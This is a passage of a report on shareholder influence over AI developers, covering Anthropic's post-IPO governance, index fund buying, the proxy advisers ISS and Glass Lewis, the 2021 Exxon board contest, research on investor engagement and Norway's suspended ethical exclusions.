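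That day Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise addresses some of the critics' concerns, but it doesn't commit the company to a particular test, delay or decision-maker.

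### Buying through an index

New York City's pension funds will buy Anthropic shares, even though Levine opposed the listing, because the funds track the Russell 3000. When the index provider adds a company, the funds' managers buy its shares to match the index, and nobody at the funds has to decide whether the company is safe, well governed or worth the price.

This weakened Levine's position, because an investor usually influences a share sale by threatening not to buy.

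Index funds will probably buy in stages. Most index providers weight a company by its freely tradable shares, and Anthropic's offering included only about 7.5 percent of its outstanding shares by value. More will become tradable as restrictions on existing holders expire, some of them around Anthropic's first earnings reports. As Anthropic's weight in an index rises, funds that track the index will have to buy more, whatever their managers think of the company's conduct by then.

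A fund can tell its managers to leave a company out, as at least one fund did with SpaceX, but its returns may then fall behind the index. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. A trustee who refuses to buy companies with more than one share class has to consider that record, though it doesn't prove that weak shareholder rights raise returns. The founders of the most promising companies may simply have the bargaining power to keep control.

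Funds could instead lobby the index providers. Between 2017 and 2023, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred companies with several share classes from joining the S&P 500. A rule like that discourages founders from keeping control through such shares, because their companies lose the index funds that would have bought in automatically. One pension fund is unlikely to get the rule restored, but the large funds that wrote to SpaceX might have some influence if they asked together.

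### Whether more shareholder power would help

Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for a year on safety grounds and its share price fell by a third. At a company with one vote per share, an activist investor could nominate directors who promised to release the model, and the other shareholders might elect them. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust could ignore the campaign. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. That warning would be much less credible if shareholders could replace the board for doing so.

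If the founders wanted to drop a safety commitment to keep up with a competitor, the same structure would protect them from shareholders who objected. In February 2026, Anthropic did drop a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. The trust could still intervene, but the founders have a say over its decisive seat on the board. They also have money at stake, since each holds shares worth about $24 billion at the first day's closing price, although they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity.

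Which danger is greater depends on what the other shareholders want, and there is little sign that they want more caution. The Irish Times reported that few investors asked about Anthropic's governance before the listing. At Meta and Alphabet, no AI proposal won much more than a third of the independent votes, even though the proposals were only requests for information or oversight. If Anthropic's Class A holders had control, they would probably push the company to grow faster. Public funds might vote differently, but they would be a small minority.

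Public funds should be careful about asking Anthropic for one vote per share, as the three officials did with SpaceX. This change might remove a protection for safety and give voting control to investors who don't share the funds' concerns. An expiry date for the founders' control would create the same problem when it took effect.

Public funds could ask Anthropic for changes that improve oversight without giving impatient investors more power. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement, let the trust fill the seventh board seat without the founders' consent, and report Class A shareholders' votes separately. It could also use its required public benefit report to describe any model it delayed and say who made the decision.

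The case for ordinary shareholder rights is stronger at SpaceX. The structure reported in May had no independent trust, so it protected Musk's control whether or not he was careful. Shareholders there might also prefer speed, but they would provide a check on Musk, and the reported plan had almost none.

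## Proxy advisers

Many of the investors who voted on AI at Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had paid for advice from ISS or Glass Lewis. Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued To Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department puts the two proxy advisers' combined market share above 90 percent. The 2026 AI votes suggest that the two firms' influence is limited, although some state officials accuse them of imposing a political agenda on American companies.

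### Why funds buy advice

Norway's fund voted on an average of 11 resolutions per meeting in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a small pension fund with shares in 3,000 companies would have to vote on about 33,000 resolutions a year. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,500 hours. About two thirds of that work would fall between April and June, so the fund would need seven or eight people in those months and very few for the rest of the year.

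A proxy adviser does the research once and sells it to many clients. Glass Lewis covers more than 30,000 meetings a year, and its clients manage over $40 trillion, according to its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. Glass Lewis also runs the software that many of these clients use to cast and record their votes.

A client can follow the adviser's standard policy, usually called the benchmark, choose a ready-made policy on a theme such as climate, or write a custom policy for the adviser to apply. A fund could use a custom policy to support every request that an AI developer report on whether it follows its own safety framework, even where the benchmark would oppose one. Most Glass Lewis clients already use a custom or thematic policy, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed ‘Four Perspectives’ Proxy Voting Research Model* (2026). ISS also sells analysis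 without recommendations, according to WTW's *Proxy advisors announce major changes* (2025).

A fund with a custom policy can still depend on its adviser's judgment. If the policy supports requests for disclosure wherever existing disclosure is inadequate, someone has to read the company's reports and decide whether they are adequate, and at a small fund that is probably the adviser.

### Policies and recommendations on AI

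Glass Lewis introduced a policy on AI oversight for meetings from January 2025. It expects companies that develop or use AI to disclose how their boards oversee it and how directors keep up with the subject, according to Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025* (2024). Winston & Strawn's *Glass Lewis 2025 U.S. Proxy Voting Policies* (2024) explains that Glass Lewis may recommend votes against directors after a material AI incident. This lets it hold directors responsible without waiting for a shareholder to file a proposal, but only after an incident has occurred.

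Glass Lewis's general approach to shareholder proposals is to leave day-to-day decisions to management. It supports a proposal when the subject is clearly linked to the company's value or risks and the company has not dealt with it adequately. These tests are much like NBIM's, and under both, requests for disclosure are more likely to win support.

ISS used to generally support several common kinds of environmental and social proposal. For 2026 it switched to judging them case by case, citing a drop in the number of such proposals, changing regulation and better disclosure by companies, according to *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Cooley suspects in *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) that political pressure also played a part.

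The new policy seems to have changed little in practice. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott 2026) reports that ISS backed 43 percent of environmental and social proposals in 2024 but 10 percent in 2025, before the policy took effect. ISS backed 13 percent in 2026.

ISS Governance also proposed case-by-case review as the baseline for subjects that some of its policies don't name. This gives it wide discretion over AI proposals, which range from water use to surveillance. Its clients might welcome a firmer policy. In an ISS survey summarized by the law firm Weil, 58 percent of investors thought it was time for companies working with AI to use a global risk framework, while 84 percent of companies and other non-investors thought it was too early.

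The table compares ISS's recommendations on five of the 2026 proposals, as Westcott reports them, with the votes of Norway's fund.

| Proposal | ISS | Norway's fund | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, Alphabet | For | Against | 12.3% |
| Training data, Meta | For | Against | 10.2% |
| AI-generated misinformation, Alphabet | Against | For | 9.3% |
| Customer data and government use, Alphabet | Against | For | 6.0% |
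| AI in the audit committee's charter, Alphabet | Against | Against | 3.7% |

Westcott does not report what ISS advised on Amazon's AI proposals, the proposals about data centers and emissions, or Meta's chatbot proposal. Glass Lewis discussed the AI votes at all three companies in July but did not say what it had recommended. Both firms sell their recommendations, so they have little reason to publish them all.

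Investors campaigned against directors at Amazon over excluded shareholder proposals, one of which concerned responsible AI. ISS backed the directors, and each director won at least 90 percent of the vote.

### How much a recommendation changes a vote

Shareholder proposals get many more votes when ISS recommends voting for them. The figures below are averages for Russell 3000 companies in the first half of 2026, from Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026).

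| Type of vote | Support when ISS was in favor | Support when ISS was opposed | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental proposals | 33% | 14% | 19 |
| Social proposals | 34% | 10% | 24 |
| Governance proposals | 41% | 17% | 24 |
| Proposals from opponents of ESG | 24% | 3% | 21 |
| Executive pay (management's own proposal) | 94.4% | 73.5% | 21 |

Cooley warns against attributing these gaps to ISS's advice. A well-drafted proposal on a serious problem would win support from both ISS and investors, even if the investors never saw ISS's report. ISS also asks investors for their views before it writes its policies, so its recommendations partly follow their opinions. Institutional investors and affiliated organizations submitted 141 of the 253 responses to its latest survey, according to Mondaq's *ISS STOXX Governance Announces Results Of Annual Global Benchmark Policy Survey*.

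The share of environmental and social proposals that ISS supported fell by 33 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. If an ISS recommendation adds 19 to 24 points to a proposal's vote, that drop alone should have cut average shareholder support by 6 to 8 points. Average support fell by about 5 points, which would fit an effect of 15 points or less. This is only a rough check because the proposals on the ballot also changed.

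In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen found a better way to isolate the effect of ISS's recommendations on votes. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at a company's executive pay if its one-year and three-year shareholder returns were both below its industry's median. Companies just below that cutoff were very similar to those just above it, but ISS was more likely to recommend voting against pay at the companies below, so a difference in votes between the two groups should come from the recommendations.

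Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies just below the cutoff were 20 percentage points more likely to get a negative recommendation and received 5 points less support on average. The cutoff changed the recommendation for only one company in five, so each negative recommendation must have reduced support by about 25 points. Malenko and Shen's actual estimate for those two years was also about 25 points.

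The effect on pay votes has probably shrunk since then. ISS tends to oppose pay that investors dislike anyway, so the raw gap should normally be larger than the true effect. Yet by 2026 the raw gap was only 21 points. At technology companies it fell from 26 points to 22 in one year. Westcott also thinks ISS is losing influence over pay, as investors rely more on their own methods. But Malenko and Shen's estimate applies only to companies near the cutoff, so the comparison isn't exact.

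The effect of an adviser's recommendation is harder to estimate for votes on AI. Investors who know little about the subject may rely on their adviser more than they do in votes on pay, or they may ignore the adviser because they routinely side with the board on social proposals. Malenko and Shen's method cannot be repeated for AI because there are too few proposals and no numerical cutoff.

At Alphabet, the AI proposal that ISS backed won 12.3 percent of the vote, while the three it opposed averaged 6.3 percent. Excluding the votes the founders control, the gap is about 13 points, well below the 24-point gap for social proposals across the market. On the same basis, the training-data proposals won only about 26 percent at both Alphabet and Meta, so ISS's endorsement was far from enough to win.

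Vote counts also don't reflect all of ISS's influence. BJ's Wholesale Club faced two environmental proposals in 2026, one from the New York State Common Retirement Fund and one from the investment firm Trillium. ISS recommended voting for both, and the proponents then withdrew them before the meeting. Westcott thinks they had probably reached agreements with the company.

### How far public funds follow

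Norway's fund voted against ISS's advice on four of the five AI proposals in the table, so it makes its own decisions, at least in this small sample.

CalPERS and New York City's pension funds also publish their own voting guidelines, and New York's funds file proposals themselves. Small funds have fewer staff, so they have more reason to follow an adviser. *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026), by the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners, predicts that public pension funds in general will keep using Glass Lewis's research, and that the version it expects them to choose will have "substantial" influence. This forecast is about pay and director votes, and it gives little evidence of how closely any particular fund follows the advice.

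### Laws and orders aimed at advisers

Texas Senate Bill 2337, passed in 2025, requires proxy advisers to disclose when they rely on "nonfinancial factors" and to send any recommendation against management to the company and clients at the same time. ISS and Glass Lewis sued in July 2025, before the law took effect. They argued that it compels speech and discriminates by viewpoint, because it doesn't place the same burden on advice that favors management.

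On 29 August 2025, a federal court blocked Texas from enforcing the law against the two firms. The order was still in place in November 2026, with no final ruling, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). The firms have since won similar orders against laws in Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma, and Westcott notes that they are also challenging Kentucky's.

The Texas order protects only ISS and Glass Lewis. As You Sow, which also offers a voting policy to investors, told its subscribers in 2025 that it would temporarily vote with management on every item at companies based or incorporated in Texas. A policy like that would cover Tesla and SpaceX.

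In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, "Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors". The order itself doesn't restrict anyone's advice. It tells federal agencies to look for ways to do so under existing law:

- The SEC must consider whether proxy advisers should register as investment advisers, as ISS already has. A federal appeals court had ruled in July 2025 that the SEC cannot regulate their advice under its rules on soliciting votes.
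- The Labor Department must examine advisers' duties to pension plans. It said in April 2026 that some advisers may be fiduciaries under ERISA, the federal law on private employers' plans. ERISA exempts government plans, so this does not directly cover advice to public funds.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an antitrust investigation the month before, must investigate together with the Justice Department.

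On 5 August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it had no current intention to challenge ISS. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the withdrawal was not an enforcement action. The department said that voting on an adviser's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns, so a small fund can keep following ISS without much worry about antitrust law.

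In September 2027, Glass Lewis will replace its benchmark recommendations with research written from four perspectives, ranging from one that gives leeway to companies with strong returns to one focused on sustainability. The benchmark will still apply to 2027 meetings, so spring 2028 will be the first main annual meeting season without it. ISS has said it has no plans to drop its own benchmark, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis Moving (Gradually) to Bespoke Policies Rather Than Benchmark*.

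Some asset managers have stopped using proxy advisers. JPMorgan's asset management arm announced in January 2026 that it would replace them with an in-house AI system for its US votes. Most public funds cannot afford to build such a system.

### Whether the complaints are fair

Critics object that two firms dominate the market, that they have conflicts of interest, and that they make investors vote as a bloc.

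The complaint about conflicts of interest has merit. ISS and Glass Lewis both sell consulting to companies whose ballots they later assess, according to ECGI's *Can AI be an unbiased proxy advisor*. They say they keep the two businesses separate, but they don't disclose their corporate clients, so outsiders can hardly check. Publishing the client lists would help investors more than the Texas law, because a conflicted adviser is at least as likely to favor management as to oppose it.

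The criticism that proxy advisers make investors vote alike looks weak on AI. If most investors followed ISS, the training-data proposals would have won a majority of independent votes. Glass Lewis's four perspectives should make votes even more varied, though Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies* warns that Glass Lewis's recommendations may become harder for the public to see.

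Defenders of the advisers reply that without them, small funds would vote with management. As You Sow's response to the Texas law supports this, since it voted with management once opposition became legally risky. A small fund's other cheap option is to copy a larger fund that announces its votes in advance, as NBIM does. But it would then rely just as much on another institution's judgment, and NBIM gives briefer reasons than an adviser gives its clients.

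### Advice on a technical subject

Few public funds employ anyone who can judge an AI developer's safety tests, and their proxy advisers are not much better able to judge them. Glass Lewis relies solely on public information, so it can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but not whether the tests behind it were any good.

The new Glass Lewis perspectives could also lead public funds to oppose AI safety proposals by default. Meridian expects the funds to choose "Foundational Governance", which presumes that environmental and social proposals are not financially material unless someone can show harm to the company, such as regulatory costs or penalties. Glass Lewis currently lists AI among its environmental and social issues. If it still does in 2027, a proposal about catastrophic risk would usually fail that test until an accident had happened.

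The "Sustainability Focused" perspective suits a universal owner better. Gunderson Dettmer describes it as covering risks that could become material over a longer period and across a whole portfolio, and as reflecting funds' interest in stable markets. But Meridian Compensation Partners expects the perspective to have negligible influence on US director and pay votes.

A fund doesn't have to accept either package. Glass Lewis plans to confirm clients' choices in late July 2027, and a fund could give it a custom rule on AI by then. The rule should ask questions that a generalist can answer from public documents:

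- Has the developer published the conditions under which it would hold back a model?
- Has it reported in the past year on whether it followed its own framework?
- Did an outside evaluator check that report?

If any answer is no, the fund would support a proposal asking for the missing information. Several funds could share the cost of a technical specialist to write the questions and update them each year. ISS or Glass Lewis could then apply the questions to every AI company in which the funds hold shares.

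## The 2021 Exxon board contest and the record of engagement

In May 2021, shareholders of Exxon Mobil, the largest American oil company, elected three directors nominated by Engine No. 1, a hedge fund that owned about 0.02 percent of the shares. Large public pension funds supported the campaign, and it is still the best-known case of investors winning a fight with a company over a global risk. But the result depended on the votes of the big index fund managers, and studies covering many companies find that engagement usually achieves much less.

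### How Engine No. 1 won

Engine No. 1 launched in December 2020 with about $250 million in assets. Within a week it said it would nominate four candidates for Exxon's 12-member board. The California State Teachers' Retirement System (CalSTRS), which owned more than $300 million of Exxon stock, endorsed them at once, according to *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (Van Wert, 2021).

The fund's case was mostly financial. Exxon's market value had halved since 2010, and its net debt had grown from $8 billion to $63 billion. By Engine No. 1's figures, Exxon was investing in oil and gas reserves that would be profitable only above $87 a barrel, while its competitors could break even at $47 to $60. If climate policy reduced demand for oil, the most expensive reserves would lose their value first. Exxon planned to put only $3 billion of its $125 billion investment budget through 2025 into hydrogen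 and carbon capture. The fund also objected that none of Exxon's independent directors had worked in the oil and gas industry.

An investor who cared only about Exxon's share price could support the same candidates as one who worried about the climate. Skadden's *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean* (2021) called the 2021 contest the first board election truly decided on environmental, social and governance issues. But *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and Westcott, 2021) reports that ISS, the proxy adviser, thought the core of the argument was Exxon's operating performance. MSCI's *Exxon Mobil* also cited the board's lack of industry expertise.

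Exxon tried to avoid the contest by appointing three new directors of its own. The appointments won over D.E. Shaw, another hedge fund, but CalSTRS publicly repeated its support for Engine No. 1. ISS then recommended three of Engine No. 1's candidates, and Glass Lewis recommended two.

The table shows how the largest index managers voted on the four candidates. The pension funds are CalSTRS, CalPERS and the New York State Common Retirement Fund.

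| Engine No. 1's candidate | Votes (millions) | Pension funds | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | 1,511 | For | For | For | For | Yes |
| Gregory Goff | 1,426 | For | For | For | No | Yes |
| Alexander Karsner | 1,218 | For | For | No | For | Yes |
| Anders Runevad | 295 | For | No | No | No | No |

The pension funds supported Runevad too, but he won the votes of only about 7 percent of Exxon's shares. Neither proxy adviser recommended him, so the index managers' votes don't fully explain the gap, though they were still decisive. The three firms held about 21 percent of Exxon's shares and cast close to 30 percent of the votes, because many other shareholders didn't vote. Karsner won his seat by 73 million votes, or 1.7 percent of the company's shares, and BlackRock alone held 283 million.

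BlackRock said it was worried about Exxon's strategy and long-term financial performance. Vanguard said Goff and Hietala would improve the board's mix of skills. Neither had to tell its clients that it was sacrificing Exxon's profits to help the climate.

The pension funds' main contribution was probably to make Engine No. 1, a tiny new hedge fund, look credible. Engine No. 1 did the expensive work, including more than a hundred meetings with institutional investors. This is close to the arrangement Gordon recommends, in which specialists run campaigns and diversified funds vote for the good campaigns.

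### What changed at Exxon

Exxon made some of the changes its critics wanted. In January 2022 it announced that it aimed to reach net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, though this excludes the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. It also raised its planned spending on low-carbon projects to as much as $30 billion for 2025 to 2030, but in late 2025 it cut the plan to about $20 billion.

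It is hard to say how much of this the new directors caused. Other oil companies made similar pledges, and in 2022 Congress increased the tax credits for capturing carbon, which made Exxon's projects more profitable.

Exxon's main business did not change. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. Oil and gas prices had begun to rise within months of the board contest, which made the strategy that Engine No. 1 had criticized more profitable and weakened the financial argument for abandoning it.

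Exxon also became more aggressive toward shareholders. In January 2024 it sued two investors, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, to block a vote on their proposal for faster emissions cuts. They withdrew the proposal, but Exxon continued the lawsuit. In June a federal judge in Texas dismissed what remained of the case after Arjuna promised not to file similar proposals again. CalPERS protested the lawsuit by voting against all 12 directors, including the three it had helped elect, but shareholders re-elected them all.

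In 2026, Exxon asked shareholders to approve moving its legal home to Texas, and 71.2 percent of the vote was in favor. The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis had both opposed the move. Exxon did not adopt the high ownership thresholds that Texas lets companies set for lawsuits and shareholder proposals, but Westcott explains that the advisers were partly concerned that the board could restrict shareholders' rights later without asking them. At the same meeting, a proposal for an independent chair won 15.2 percent, its lowest result in the 16 years it had been on the ballot.

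Exxon has also invited individual shareholders to have their shares voted automatically as the board recommends. Westcott estimates that about 3 percent of all shares are involved, more than Karsner's winning margin in 2021. New York City's pension funds proposed that Exxon offer these shareholders more voting options, but the proposal won only 23.5 percent of the vote, even with ISS's support.

An investor can win a board contest and still have little lasting influence. Three directors out of 12 can be outvoted, and they may come to agree with their colleagues. An AI safety campaign that won seats would need to know in advance what it wanted its directors to do, and to keep its allies together for years afterwards.

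### How often engagement succeeds

Most engagement happens in private and never leads to a board contest. *Active Ownership* (Karakaş 2015) summarizes a study by Karakaş, Elroy Dimson and Xi Li, who obtained one large asset manager's records of its private engagements. The records covered 2,152 attempts to change something at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the company made the change.

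| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Success rate, all requests | 18% |
| Success rate, environmental and social requests | 13% |
| Success rate, governance requests | 24% |
| Average time to success | About 1.5 years |
| Extra return in the year after first contact, successful attempts | 7.1% |
| Extra return, unsuccessful attempts | None detected |

The extra return is how much a company's shares outperformed those of similar-sized companies. The researchers conclude that such engagement benefits shareholders when it works and doesn't harm them when it fails. If so, a public fund takes little financial risk by engaging with companies this way.

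But the returns don't prove that the requests made the companies more valuable. Well-run companies with good prospects may be more willing to agree to an investor's request, and their shares might have risen anyway. The researchers found that companies were more likely to agree if they had the capacity to change and a reputation to protect. The success rate comes from the asset manager's own records, and a manager has some reason to count generously.

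Later research on engagement is less encouraging about company performance. Barko found that successful engagements were followed by higher share returns, as in the earlier study, but not by significant changes in profitability. He also found that engagement was less likely to succeed at companies where a few shareholders held much of the stock.

Public campaigns have a mixed record as well. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) credits them with getting FedEx to review its executive severance policies and helping persuade Netflix to hold annual director elections. These are modest governance changes. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold banks and large emitters to their climate pledges, closed in May 2026. It concluded that this approach "only works at the margins" without stronger laws.

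### Companies that would have changed anyway

An investor can achieve a high success rate by asking companies for things they already plan to do. For example, a fund could ask an AI developer to publish a document that a new law will soon require, then record a success when it is published. This selection problem makes most claims about the effects of engagement hard to trust.

A randomized experiment avoids this problem. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) reports one in which an index provider wrote to 300 companies chosen at random from 1,227. The letters encouraged each company to commit to a science-based climate target so that it could stay in the provider's climate indices.

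After a year, 63 of the 300 companies that received a letter (21.0 percent) had committed to a target, compared with 15.7 percent of the others. About 47 of the 63 would probably have committed without a letter. An investor with no control group could have claimed credit for all 63, nearly four times the estimated effect.

The letters did have some effect, though, and they cost almost nothing. *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (Kölbel and Heeb, 2024) reports that the difference in target adoption was 6.4 percentage points within two years, and that the letters reduced companies' reported emissions by about 18 percent after four years. The second figure is surprisingly large. Even if the extra 6.4 percent of companies had cut their emissions to zero, a simple average would have fallen by only 6.4 percent if no other companies had made cuts. Either many companies cut emissions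 without adopting a target, or the estimate is too high.

The experiment also tested more than dialogue, because the letters reminded companies of an existing rule that would exclude them from an index. A public fund that tracks an index can't credibly threaten a large AI company with exclusion.

The best evidence on engagement by a large group of investors comes from Climate Action 100+, a coalition that CalPERS helped found and that targeted Exxon. CalPERS's Anne Simpson chaired the coalition's steering committee at the time of the Exxon vote, which she called "a day of reckoning", according to 3BL Media.

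*Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?* (Hastreiter, 2026) tests whether the coalition changed the companies it targeted. It compares changes at those companies after the coalition's launch in December 2017 with changes at other large emitters in the same industries over the same years.

The coalition chose its targets in two ways, which helps Hastreiter deal with the selection problem. It picked the first 100 companies mechanically, by ranking emissions in a database. Six months later it added 61 more without publishing a clear criterion, and investors told him they had relied on their own knowledge of the companies.

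| Outcome | First 100 companies | 61 companies picked by investors |
|---|---|---|
| Climate disclosure in annual reports | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Emissions per unit of output | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ambition of targets for 2025 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ambition of targets for 2035 | No clear effect | Improved by 0.61 |
| Ambition of targets for 2050 | Improved by 0.42, weak evidence | Improved by 1.16 |

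The numbers are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much companies in the same sector differed at the start.

The coalition appears to have worked mainly where investors chose the targets themselves, as the selection problem would lead us to expect. A more favorable explanation is that the hand-picked companies may have been easier to influence, since the first 100 companies were nearly twice as large on average as the others. Investors told Hastreiter that choosing the right company is part of the "art of engagement". This is a sensible way for a fund to use a small staff, but it makes the fund's success rate weak evidence of what its engagement caused.

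Hastreiter also found no general sign that companies improved more when coalition members owned more of their shares. Members owned an average of 4 percent of the targeted companies in 2017 and 19.5 percent by 2023. This finding weakens the case for plans such as Alex Friedman's "capital compact" on AI, which depend on assembling a very large pool of money.

The study's emissions data end in 2022, before the coalition first explicitly asked for emissions cuts in 2023. Chuah and colleagues (2025) found that the targeted companies did reduce their emissions relative to revenue. Hastreiter replies that revenue rises and falls with oil prices, and that their measure omits the emissions from using a company's products. He discloses that he works for a research center that supplies data to the coalition, though this is unlikely to bias him toward finding that the coalition had failed.

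Even successful engagement may not reduce emissions. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) examined companies that adopted long-term net-zero commitments and found little evidence of large or immediate cuts.

### The conditions for success at AI developers

Engine No. 1 had several advantages at Exxon that an AI safety campaign might lack.

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, like Exxon, have one vote per share and no controlling owner, so an investor could in principle win a board contest at any of them. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold a majority of the votes and would defeat any candidate they opposed. At Anthropic, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the board between them, so an outside investor's candidate would also have little chance. Private dialogue is still possible at Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic, but Barko's finding on concentrated ownership suggests it is less likely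 to work.

A decade of poor returns had also made Exxon's shareholders willing to listen, whereas shareholders in AI companies have mostly enjoyed rising share prices and have less reason to. A campaign at an AI company would need evidence that carelessness was costing shareholders money, such as lawsuits, lost customers or a serious accident. If the evidence is an accident, it may come too late to prevent the worst harm.

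The universal-owner argument is also harder to make for AI companies. Charlie Penner, who led the Exxon campaign, pointed out that energy companies were only about 3 percent of the S&P 500, so an index investor should care mainly about climate damage to the other 97 percent. An investor who slows AI companies puts a much larger part of its portfolio at risk.

Engine No. 1 also had support from large shareholders at a favorable time. BlackRock voted against 255 directors over environmental issues in the year to June 2021, up from 55 the year before, according to Van Wert. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have since pulled back from supporting climate proposals, partly because of political pressure, and there is little reason to expect them to lead on AI.

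Public funds can seek allies among other public funds. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, belongs to For the Long Term, a network of Democratic state and city finance officials who oversee $2.5 trillion in pension assets, according to *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry*. But the Exxon vote suggests that pension funds alone would fall far short of a majority.

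The last advantage was that everyone could check whether the request had been met. Shareholders could see whether Exxon had new directors, and they can follow its emissions in tons. Emissions data are far from perfect. For example, only 46 of the companies targeted by Climate Action 100+ appear among the top 100 emitters in another widely used database. But investors agree on what they are trying to measure.

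There is no agreed measure of AI safety. A developer can count its tests or the incidents it has found, but neither count gives the probability of a catastrophe, and a fall in reported incidents could mean the developer has stopped looking for them. If a fund asks only for "safer AI", it will have no way to tell whether the company has complied.

The fund can instead ask about conduct, for example whether the developer had an outside evaluator test its latest model before release and published the result. The answer is easy to check, but this approach has the same weakness as a climate target, because a company can do what the fund asks without becoming much safer.

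Companies that Climate Action 100+ engaged improved their targets for 2035 and 2050 but not for 2025, perhaps because today's executives won't have to meet the distant ones. An AI developer might likewise promise strict precautions for some future, more dangerous system and change nothing about its next release, so a fund should ask for commitments that apply to the next model.

### Engagement on AI so far

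Clear cases of investors changing a company's AI disclosure or policy are rare, and the few known ones have little to do with preventing catastrophes. In 2026 the conservative investment firm Inspire Investing asked Alphabet to report on the water its AI data centers use. Westcott reports that Alphabet responded with a supplement to its proxy statement describing its commitments on water. The proposal won only 1.5 percent of the vote, which suggests that a company may publish something even when a proposal has little support. But Alphabet was defending its record and may have told investors little that was new.

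Levine asked Palantir to commission an independent human rights inquiry into its work for US immigration authorities. New York City's pension funds held $457 million of Palantir's stock, but there is no public sign that the company agreed.

Hedge funds have had more success in pushing companies to use AI faster. Starboard Value urged TripAdvisor to speed up its use of AI to cut costs, and won four of the ten seats on an expanded board in a settlement. Irenic Capital made a similar demand of Snap, which announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 16 percent of its staff and use more AI. Snap may have already planned this, so the selection problem applies here too. Neither company is a leading AI developer, but an investor could use the same methods to demand faster releases at Microsoft or Amazon, and could probably promise shareholders a profit more easily than a safety campaigner could.

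## Norway's suspended exclusions and the effect of selling shares

In August 2025, Norway's oil fund sold its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, because Israel used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. The US government protested, and in November Norway's parliament suspended all new ethical exclusions. The fund can still vote and talk to companies, but it can no longer threaten to exclude them on ethical grounds. How much influence it has lost depends on how much selling shares affects a company, and most economic research suggests the effect is small.

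### How the exclusions worked

Norway's parliament has set ethical criteria for the fund since 2004. The government created the Council on Ethics that November to judge companies against them, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Council on Ethics*. The criteria cover products such as tobacco, nuclear weapons and coal for power stations, and conduct such as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption.

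A conduct case went through four steps:

1. The Council investigated a company, sometimes for years, and asked for its side of the story.
2. If the Council found an unacceptable risk that the company would contribute to serious violations, it recommended exclusion. In less certain cases it could recommend keeping the company under observation.
3. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank, made the decision and usually followed the recommendation. It could choose engagement instead.
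4. The fund sold its shares, and the Council then published its full reasoning.

The Council looked at the risk of future violations and treated past misconduct as evidence of that risk, so a company could return to the fund by changing. The fund excluded the mining company Rio Tinto in 2008 over pollution from a mine in Indonesia and readmitted it in 2019, after the company sold its interest in the mine.

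None of the criteria mentioned AI. The closest precedent is probably the fund's 2022 exclusion of Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance-software company, over the risk that governments would use its products to violate human rights. The Council could have handled a similar case about AI surveillance, but it would have had more trouble with the danger of an AI catastrophe, because its cases relied on documented abuses.

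### Caterpillar and the suspension

The fund sold its 1.2 percent stake in Caterpillar, worth about $2.1 billion, at the same time as its shares in five Israeli banks. Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* reports that the US State Department said it was "very troubled". Leading Republicans called for visa restrictions on the fund's managers and tariffs on Norway. More than half of the fund's investments are in the United States, so it had good reason to fear retaliation.

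The same reasoning could have applied to much larger companies. A United Nations special rapporteur had criticized Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft that summer for their business with Israel. Dagens PS's *Förslaget* reports that Jens Stoltenberg, Norway's finance minister, told the Financial Times he wanted to prevent the rules from forcing the fund to sell its shares in all three.

Selling the shares would have been a large bet. Together with Meta, the three companies made up about $140 billion of the fund's holdings on the most recent figures, or nearly 9 percent of its equities. If the four beat the rest of the portfolio by 10 percentage points in a year, a fund without them would earn about 0.9 points less, or $14 billion. It would earn about that much more if they trailed by 10 points, but a fund that exists to own the whole market tries to avoid such bets.

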